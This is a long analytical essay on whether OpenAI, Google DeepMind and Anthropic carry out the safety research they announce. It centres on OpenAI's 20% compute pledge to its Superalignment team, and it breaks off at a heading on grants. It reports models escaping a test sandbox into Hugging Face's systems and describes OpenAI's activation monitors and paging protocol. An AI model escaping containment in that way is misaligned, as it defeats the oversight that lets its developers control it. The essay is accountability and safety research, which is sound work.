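# Do frontier AI developers carry out the safety research plans they announce?

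## What safety overviews announce and how to tell whether it was done

A technical safety overview sets out an AI company's whole approach to making advanced AI safe, including the research it intends to do. The companies that write them are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published overviews or something close to one. People outside these companies see little of the work itself, so they rely on such documents to learn what research is supposed to be under way.

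Much of that research concerns alignment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the alignment problem as getting AI systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests, rather than goals that nobody intended. One looser sense, discussed in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), is task reliability, where an AI counts as aligned if it does what people want it to do. In that sense, ordinary product improvement is alignment work, and a company could honestly count it towards a safety promise.

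### Three overviews

OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*, a web page of July 5, 2023 that also advertised jobs. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, was to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured and set a four-year target. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good as a person at alignment research, and then use it for the harder job of aligning stronger systems. To do this, the team had to find a training method that works where people cannot judge the answers, and check the resulting model for problems. It would then deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

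Google DeepMind's counterpart, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), runs to more than a hundred pages. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that equals or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it concentrates on misuse by people and on misalignment. It proposes to address misalignment by training the model well and then, in case the training failed, monitoring the model and limiting its access as if it were an employee who might be disloyal.

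Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (February 2026) is a web page of goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Most of the goals have a target date, and Anthropic logs its changes to the goals. The roadmap is the easiest of the three overviews to check, but also the least complete, because it covers only some of the company's priorities.

### The research terms

Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge, often with help from other AI. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI could look for flaws and show a person the few lines that matter. The researchers favour a version called debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human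 judge.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A model consists largely of weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as parameters for the strength of connections in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly without labelling them, which makes them hard to interpret. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature will match something a person can name.

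Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and chain-of-thought monitoring means checking that text for signs of trouble. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), this works only if a person can follow the reasoning and the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Changes in training or model design could remove either condition. Researchers from all three companies co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls the opportunity "fragile".

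### Pledges, bets, goals and forecasts

In a resource pledge, a company promises money, staff or compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that companies use to train, run and study AI models. OpenAI's promised fifth of compute is the plainest example. Checking such a pledge takes something like a ledger of how the company used its resources, and outsiders seldom get to see one.

A research bet is a line of research that a developer says it will pursue because it expects the work to produce useful results. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet". Shah and colleagues planned to focus their oversight work "most heavily on debate", although the evidence for it was mixed. They cite an experiment in which debate did not significantly beat asking the weak judge model directly, at least when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. A developer carries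 out a bet by doing the research, even if the method fails.

Dated goals look like the simplest statements to check, because each has a stated result and a deadline. OpenAI gave itself until July 2027 to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Anthropic's goals are smaller and have nearer deadlines, and a few would be hard to fail. One is to either publish a proposal by January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Anthropic would miss that goal only by doing neither, so meeting it would be weak evidence that the company also meets harder ones.

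The fourth kind of statement is the forecast. OpenAI believed in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. Anthropic thinks its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. A developer can't carry out a forecast about the world, but the forecast does indicate when safety research would be needed. Research that arrives after the systems it was meant for is late, even if it meets its official deadline. Some forecasts concern the company's own conduct. Anthropic expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by the time such automation arrives, which is a weaker commitment than a promise.

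### How firmly the wording binds

OpenAI's firmest commitment in the announcement was on compute, which it wrote that it was "dedicating", in the present tense and without conditions. It was more careful about the four-year goal, which it called "incredibly ambitious" and "not guaranteed" to succeed. It was least definite about the research itself, expecting its priorities to "evolve substantially" and probably to include entirely new areas. Readers can therefore hold OpenAI to the compute and to a serious attempt at the goal, but hardly to the particular list of methods.

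Google DeepMind's researchers committed to less. Shah and colleagues ask readers to take the approach as "exploratory", and describe it as a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". In the company's own summary, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) call the paper a "starting point". The sentence about debate is firmer than most because it contains a plan and a ranking. But it gives no date, budget or headcount, which leaves readers to check whether debate got the largest share of the oversight work.

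Anthropic commits more firmly to reporting on its safety goals than to meeting them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company commits to keeping a roadmap, saying whether it met the goals, and discussing any failures in its periodic Risk Reports. The policy describes the goals themselves as "not hard commitments", the same words used in the February version that introduced the roadmap. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, also read the goals as non-binding. Anthropic does say it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it could not deliver. By that standard, it should change a goal because it has learned something new rather than because it has fallen behind.

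OpenAI's compute commitment is the firmest promise in these documents, but outsiders can barely observe how a company uses its compute. The companies made their loosest promises about published research, which outsiders can check much more easily.

### The outcome codes

Each announced item gets one of seven codes, based on the same criteria for every company. Each code applies to a single statement, so one document can have several.

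| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Carried out | The developer did what it announced. Any delay goes beside the code. |
| Partly carried out | The developer did a substantial part and left out the rest. |
| Expanded | The developer did the work and then took it further than it had announced. |
| Replaced | The developer gave the plan up for a stated reason, in favour of named other work. |
| Dropped | The developer gave the plan up without a stated reason or without naming other work. |
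| Not yet due | The date lies ahead and the developer is still pursuing the goal. |
| Cannot be checked | Public evidence does not settle whether the work happened. |

The condition in the sixth row matters for long plans because a company can abandon a four-year goal in its first year. It should not be excused for the other three years just because the deadline hasn't passed.

If a company closes a team it announced but another team continues the research, the code for the research depends on whether the new team is pursuing the same question by recognisably the same method. OpenAI's wording supports this reading, since OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". The announcement of the team gets its own code. A general assurance that safety work continues elsewhere in the company is not enough. Without a named project, a paper or a person who will vouch for it, the research is coded "cannot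 be checked".

Unpublished work is harder to check. Anthropic promised an internal report on how its policies for keeping customer data affect its ability to catch misuse. In *Previous goals*, an archive of former roadmap entries, the company gives the completion date as March 29, 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic can read the report, but the company promised only an internal one. Its claim of completion is also specific, and it shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, some of whom could contradict a false entry. "Carried out" seems fair if qualified with "on the company's account". Where a company promised research and has since published nothing about it, the right code is "cannot be checked", because silence is equally consistent with a dropped project and a secret one.

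Developers can also narrow a goal before its deadline. In April 2026 Anthropic described a small mock-up of its research systems under extreme security, which would include isolated networks and matching physical controls. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", but said it had prioritised other work over the physical controls. Measured against the April description, which is what readers had seen, the goal was "partly carried out". A more favourable code could be justified, because the part with a deadline was only an inventory and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, and Anthropic did make the inventory. The working rule is to judge a goal by its earliest public wording and note later edits and moved dates beside the code, since otherwise a developer could get a perfect record by rewriting its goals.

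A plan that ends because an experiment failed counts as "replaced" if the developer reports the finding and names what it will do instead. A negative finding is a good reason to stop, and penalizing companies for stopping would reward them for persisting with methods they know do not work. In one small borderline case, Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. This part of the goal counts as "replaced" because the reason is on record and the existing reviews continue, but it only barely qualifies because the company was already doing those reviews.

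### Inputs, outputs and results

These codes measure follow-through, which is how fully a developer carried out its announced plan, not whether the plan made AI safer. It helps to distinguish inputs, outputs and results. Inputs are what a company spends. Outputs are what its researchers produce with that spending, such as papers, tools and tests. Results are what then proves true of AI systems, for instance that a method catches a misaligned model.

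OpenAI's announcement contains all three. The fifth of its compute is an input, the automated alignment researcher is an output, and solved alignment is a result. In a footnote, OpenAI said that a solution has to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. A company could keep such a pledge by using all the promised compute and still find nothing, or it could use a tenth of that compute and find something important. Critics who point to the compute used and defenders who point to the papers may therefore both be right, because the critics are judging inputs and the defenders are judging outputs.

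Results are usually the hardest of the three to check, but a developer can make them checkable by how it words the goal. Anthropic committed to building an internal method at least as good at getting round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses in those safeguards. The method can therefore be measured against what the participants achieved. OpenAI's "core technical challenges" are far more open to interpretation, even with the footnote.

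### The evidence and its weak points

The main evidence about compute and internal priorities comes from people who worked at the companies. Fortune (2024) reported, from about half a dozen sources, that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute to the Superalignment team. Insiders have access to information that outsiders don't, but readers can't question unnamed sources or tell how much of the company's records those sources saw.

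Anyone can check publication records, but they leave out work a company doesn't publish. They also lag, since a paper may report work that began before the announcement. Team histories (who led which group and when it closed) are good evidence of shifting priorities, but they don't reliably show that a particular line of research stopped.

The people who write companies' retrospectives know most about the work, but they also choose what to include. Pistillo and colleagues similarly complain that companies' disclosures about handing AI research over to AI agents are voluntary, sporadic and based on the companies' own metrics. Self-graded roadmaps at least fix the goals in advance, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets those goals, judges the progress and decides what to redact, and so ends up "grading its own homework".

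Experiments that changed a plan are unusually informative because readers can examine the published reason for the change. That reason may not be the only one, though. A disappointing result can coincide with a staff departure or a shortage of compute, and the company decides which of these to write about.

With outside scorecards, someone other than the company judges its conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on their public conduct. Such scores can reflect only what a company discloses, so a developer that does the work without disclosing it may score no better than one that never did it.

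## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute: what insiders and reporters say

Since May 2024, people who worked at OpenAI have consistently told reporters that the Superalignment team received far less than the fifth of OpenAI's compute that the company had promised for superintelligence alignment. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording was so loose that a small allocation in the first year might have been compatible with it.

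### The wording

OpenAI made the pledge twice on the same web page, in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, it announced that it was starting a team "and dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the 20% would go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". "This effort" most naturally means the new team, while "the problem" could cover work on it by anyone at the company. Later that month, Leike used both versions in one sentence of a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), saying the compute was going "to this effort, or to the effort of" aligning superintelligence.

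The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later purchases don't raise the amount it promised. Even that base is unclear, because a company can secure compute by signing a contract for chips it can't use for another year. Many readers missed the base date. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so the base seemed to include compute OpenAI would secure over the pledge's four years. A year later, five US senators questioned OpenAI in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). They described the pledge as "20 percent of its computing resources", with no date.

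OpenAI did not say what the 20% measured (chips, hours of use or money), set no schedule, and gave outsiders no way to check it. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation from May 2024, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether OpenAI meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

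### What a fifth could amount to

We can illustrate how much the interpretation matters with made-up numbers, which are not estimates of OpenAI's real compute. Let C be the amount of computing that the chips OpenAI held in July 2023 can do in one year, and suppose the company's total doubles every year.

Under an "even spread" reading, OpenAI must provide a fifth of C once, in four equal parts of 0.05C. Under a "reserved chips" reading, it must set aside a fifth of the 2023 chips for the whole period, which provides 0.2C every year.

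| Year of the pledge | Company total | Even spread, as a share of the total | Reserved chips, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (to July 2024) | C | 5% | 20% |
| Second | 2C | 2.5% | 10% |
| Third | 4C | 1.25% | 5% |
| Fourth (to July 2027) | 8C | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| All four years | 15C | 1.3% | 5.3% |

Reserved chips come to 0.8C over four years, four times as much as the even spread. The senators' version, a fifth of whatever the company has each year, would come to 3C, fifteen times as much as the even spread.

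In April 2026, a New Yorker profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, reported how much compute the team received. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put the amount at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to passages quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. In the first year, that is at most a tenth of what reserved chips would have provided, and between a fifth and two fifths of what an even spread would have provided. These fractions would be a little higher if the four people meant a share of a later, larger total. But for 2% of that total to match the even spread, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow two and a half times within the team's short life.

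Even if the team received little compute in its first year, OpenAI could still have planned to provide most of it later. Suppose the team had received 0.02C in each of the first three years. The remaining 0.14C would have been less than 2% of OpenAI's compute in the fourth year, when the total was 8C. A team that kept a share of 1% to 2% for all four years would have received between 0.15C and 0.3C, which is roughly the 0.2C that an even spread requires. These totals assume that OpenAI's compute doubled every year. If it had not grown at all, the same share would have produced only 0.04C to 0.08C.

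So on its weakest reading, the pledge required very little of a fast-growing company, but OpenAI presented it as a larger commitment. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported, and Farrow and Marantz thought the promised compute might be worth more than a billion dollars. Researchers who joined the team because of the announcement had little reason to expect only a couple of percent of OpenAI's compute.

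### What people on the team described

Kahn gives the most detailed account of how the team got its compute. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the team received its allocation through that ordinary process. Between quarterly meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. According to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, OpenAI's leadership routinely rejected the team's flex requests, even though the team's total budget never came near 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

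The team asked for more compute than it got. The refusals rule out the innocent explanation that a team this small (about 25 people at the end) couldn't design experiments fast enough to use a fifth of the company's chips, at least at first. One source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although it did publish some research.

A member of the team gave TechCrunch a similar account, saying that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for compute, which blocked its work. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, an online timeline of the departures, quotes this account. The team member may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the TechCrunch article and Kahn's are not necessarily independent.

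On May 17, 2024, as he left OpenAI, Leike wrote on X under his own name that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time". Leike is the best-placed witness on record, since he ran the team and made its case to management, but he was leaving after a dispute and did not say what percentage of compute his team received.

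A researcher on the team told Farrow and Marantz that most of its compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If that is right, even the estimate of 1% to 2% could be too high, depending on how the four people counted. For example, if the team had 2% of OpenAI's chips, and those chips did half as much work as the company's average, it had only 1% of the computing power. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. In the passages that thezvi quotes, the denial directly follows the claim about reserved hardware, and OpenAI does not separately address the 1% to 2% estimate.

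The most damaging detail is that when Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told The New Yorker that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". This leads thezvi to conclude that Superalignment "was always fake", but the evidence supports a weaker claim. The account of Murati's remark is a second-hand report of a private conversation, and it shows at most what one executive thought once the team was already asking for its compute. Altman and others may have meant the promise in July 2023 and found out later what it would require. That would still be a failure to plan, because OpenAI chose the 20% figure itself.

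### When the shortage began

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and most of the staff revolted until he returned. Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the firing, never came back to work, although he formally left only in May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after this crisis. They thought the team had lost its only member with enough influence inside the company to argue for its share.

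Another source disagreed and told Kahn that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true if an early shortage worsened after November, but they suggest different causes. If the team was getting a reasonable allocation until November, then OpenAI had begun to keep its promise before a power struggle interfered. A shortage from the first quarter would suggest that management had never set the compute aside. Leike's "past few months" fits a decline after the crisis, while Murati's reported remark fits a promise that nobody had budgeted for. The team's first two quarterly budgets would probably show which explanation is right, but OpenAI has not published them.

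### The end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure the same week Leike resigned. According to Kahn, OpenAI then told the team's remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. OpenAI described the change more gently in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), saying that it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI was already breaking up the team before its leaders' departures became public. The team had lasted a little over ten months of a four-year plan, and OpenAI later closed at least one other safety team.

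If OpenAI had promised the 20% to the team, it gave up on that promise when it closed the team in May 2024, even if it had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. If it had promised the compute for work on the problem, other teams could still use it.

### OpenAI's replies

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike on X the next day. They thanked him and described what they thought safety work needed, including "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and world-class security. Kahn quotes nothing from their post about the 20%. Kahn takes the post to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical work about future, more powerful ones. That is a respectable position on safety research and could have been a reason to move compute away from the team, but Altman and Brockman did not give it as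 one.

OpenAI addressed the pledge itself only after the senators wrote on July 22, 2024. They asked whether the company planned to honour it and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research. OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise, so it did not have to give a percentage. In NDTV's summary, OpenAI now described the promise as 20% of its computing power for "safety-related research over multiple years". On August 1 Altman wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". In its letter, OpenAI also said that this had always been the intention.

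The 2023 page partly supports that claim. In it, OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but to superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. It also described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse. A reader in 2023 is unlikely to have guessed that this existing work could count towards the promised 20%. If it does count, OpenAI may have met part of its pledge with compute it was going to use anyway.

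### Testimony under oath

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued Altman and the company, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Several of the people in this story testified, but press reports of their testimony add little about compute.

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. According to the Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, and that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without the work of the teams it dissolved. Under cross-examination she agreed that developing commercial AI products took computing power, but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She gave no figure for the Superalignment team's compute. According to the newspaper, she learned at the end of 2024 that the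 Superalignment team would be disbanded, but every report from the time dates this months earlier. She may have been thinking of her own team's closure, or the reporter may have confused the two. Her testimony is better evidence about the company's general direction than about the Superalignment team.

*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports Sutskever's testimony that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". His testimony makes the reported allocation look worse, but it is not evidence of its size. Murati, who gave a video deposition, would have been the ideal witness on whether the commitment had ever been realistic. Futurism's *Under Oath* instead emphasizes her statement that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

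An advisory jury sided with OpenAI over Musk, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU reports in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders, so the verdict isn't evidence of whether the company delivered the compute it promised.

### How much unnamed sources can establish

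People on a team know first-hand whether they asked for compute and whether they got it, so matching accounts from about six people are good evidence that the refusals happened, even though the sources are unnamed.

A percentage is harder to know. Anyone who calculates one needs the company's total compute, which most researchers may never see, and has to decide whether to count the chips that answer customers' questions. Neither Kahn nor the New Yorker passages explain how the sources did this. Logs of chip-hours by project and chip type would settle the figure and show how much other teams spent on superintelligence alignment, which members of one team can only guess. Still, the errors would have to be enormous for OpenAI to have met the reserved-chips reading, which requires 20%, ten times the higher reported figure of 2%. A smaller error would matter on the even-spread reading, because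 a true share of 5% would mean the team got what it was due in its first year.

The four people who spoke to The New Yorker may include some of Kahn's sources from two years earlier, so the number of separate witnesses is also unclear.

OpenAI's exit agreements affected who was willing to speak. Kahn's sources wanted anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement clause or forfeit that equity. Those who signed could still lose it if they criticised OpenAI in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. After Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision on taking back equity and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. OpenAI later assured the senators that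 it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

Because of these terms, the lack of named critics before May 2024 is almost meaningless as evidence that the compute was arriving. Someone who had seen the team get its 20% could have said so without risking any equity, although confidentiality rules might have kept them from giving numbers. Kahn found nobody who said this. Reporters tend to hear from people with a grievance, so the absence of such accounts is only modest evidence that the team did not get its 20%, but the other evidence supports the same conclusion.

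### The 20% overhead of August 2026

Two years later OpenAI published another 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. It accompanied a pause in training. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. On August 7, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework.

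OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, on its latest models intended for release. During the two-week pause, it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared.

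The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit in which a model produces text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to produce output. Fortune (2026) described this more loosely, as a 20% burden on "aspects of training".

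This figure is a percentage of the work that OpenAI monitors, so the amount of compute rises and falls with that work. The pledge was a percentage of a fixed quantity from July 2023. Monitoring is also a routine part of operating dangerous models, whereas the pledge was for research into a problem that OpenAI said it could not yet solve. And 20% of the monitored work could be a small part of the company's compute. If monitored inference made up a tenth of the total, the overhead would be 2% of the total.

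OpenAI could still count the monitoring overhead toward its pledge. In the illustration above, the company's total compute is 8C in the fourth year of the pledge, so a 2% overhead comes to 0.16C. That is most of the 0.2C that an even spread requires over all four years. Under Altman's 2024 wording, which counts any safety effort, OpenAI could come close to keeping its promise in that year alone just by monitoring its models. Under the 2023 wording, it would have to argue that watching today's models for break-ins is part of solving superintelligence alignment.

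The pause does show that by 2026 OpenAI would accept what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" for safeguards. But it paused after its models had broken into another company, so this is a different test from a promise to fund long-term research in advance.

### The outcome code

The compute pledge is coded "cannot be checked" because OpenAI's earliest wording left room for teams other than Superalignment, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute those teams used. "Dropped" would fit if OpenAI had promised the compute to the Superalignment team alone. "Not yet due" could apply until July 2027, but the main evidence that OpenAI is still pursuing the goal is its own assurance from 2024. A note beside the code should say that, according to insiders, the Superalignment team received about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, and that OpenAI has since described the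 purpose of the pledge more broadly. OpenAI probably did not keep the promise as most people understood it in 2023.

The evidence about the team itself is clearer and supports classifying it as "dropped". OpenAI presented the team as the centre of a four-year effort, closed it within a year, and offered only a general assurance that its research teams would take over the work.

OpenAI could still change the first code, but only by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 5, 2023, and how many chip-hours it has spent on each superintelligence alignment project since then.

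## What became of the Superalignment research agenda

OpenAI's Superalignment team published its best-known paper, on weak models supervising stronger ones, in December 2023. Two more papers co-written by its former head appeared after the team closed in May 2024. OpenAI still pursues a broader version of the team's central goal, which was to build an automated alignment researcher. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment, by March 2028, eight months after the original plan's deadline for solving alignment.

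The July 2023 plan for building that researcher consisted of a training method, checks on the resulting model and a stress test. For the training method, OpenAI proposed research on scalable oversight and on generalization, meaning how a model extends what people have taught it to tasks they can't supervise. To check the model, OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internals.

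### Weak models supervising strong ones

The work on generalization led to the December paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Companies align chatbots largely by having people rate their answers, which stops working when a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can judge. No superhuman model existed to experiment on, so the paper studied an analogy in which a small model supervised a much larger one, as humans would supervise a superhuman model.

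They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling for how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

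If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

A student might not beat the labels it learns from, since it could simply copy their errors. The researchers hoped that a large model would already have learned a lot during pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, can probably also judge to some extent whether that code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels would then only need to bring out what the model had already learned.

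The team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by training on weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A reward for confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
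| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Extra training on the answers without the ratings, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The reward for confidence makes the student more likely to keep its own answer when the label is different. With this reward, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (a model from 2019) scored close to GPT-3.5 on the language tests. The chess method improved results only slightly on the language tests and not at all on predicting preferences.

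The result on preferences is the most worrying, because that task comes from the process of aligning ChatGPT. Developers train a reward model to predict what people prefer and use its scores to train the chatbot. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

The researchers had worried that students would copy their supervisors' mistakes, and they found that this happened. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share on the language tests by 15 points. But finding that moment required the correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human ability. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors'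 mistakes than smaller ones.

Two features of the set-up probably make the results look too good. Future models will be very good at predicting what people say, including their errors, whereas GPT-4 had no special training in predicting a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also seen a lot of human-level work in its pretraining text, and no such text exists for superhuman abilities. The team partly addressed this second problem with image models, where a student pretrained without labels still did much better than its supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet. The team did not test whether a reward model trained this way would stay accurate once another model was learning to get high scores from it. They described their methods as proofs of concept rather than something to deploy.

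Researchers outside OpenAI soon took up the idea. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared the month the team closed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and the training objective. It also warns against training the strong model for too long on weak labels, which is consistent with the OpenAI team's observations.

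### Critiques and solutions that are easier to check

OpenAI's researchers were working on scalable oversight before the plan existed, and published a paper on model-written critiques in 2022. The next major result came in June 2024, a month after the team closed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in code, partly using bugs that people had inserted on purpose. CriticGPT's critiques helped human reviewers find more problems, although it sometimes invented problems too.

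*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* followed in July. The researchers trained a strong model to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model could check. They also trained it to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the checker would become harder to fool. After this training, people also found the honest solutions easier to check.

Leike co-wrote both papers but had left OpenAI before either appeared. The papers are evidence that the team was doing the oversight research it had announced, and that OpenAI allowed the results to be published after it closed the team. They don't show that OpenAI started any new research after the closure.

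### Checking models and making misaligned ones

OpenAI was also working on automated interpretability before the plan. In May 2023, its researchers used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in GPT-2 respond to. After the team closed, OpenAI published work on sparse autoencoders. In August 2026, it described live monitoring that automatically searches both the behaviour and the internals of models in training, as the 2023 plan had proposed.

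OpenAI has added outside checks and public reporting. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Research and releases* also lists a framework for disclosing misalignment, published with six initial reports.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The 2023 announcement had also called for evidence and arguments, but their purpose was to convince experts that alignment had been solved. A safety case needs to show less, since it only has to justify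 continuing with one particular system.

There is less published evidence of the stress test. The closest match is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which OpenAI researchers published in June 2025. They trained models on bad advice in one narrow field, such as health, and the models became misaligned much more generally. The researchers then found internal features that distinguished these models from normal ones. Much as the plan described, they deliberately trained misaligned models and showed that a technique could detect them. But they tested only one technique, while the plan was to test the "entire alignment pipeline" against the worst kinds of misalignment.

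### The grants

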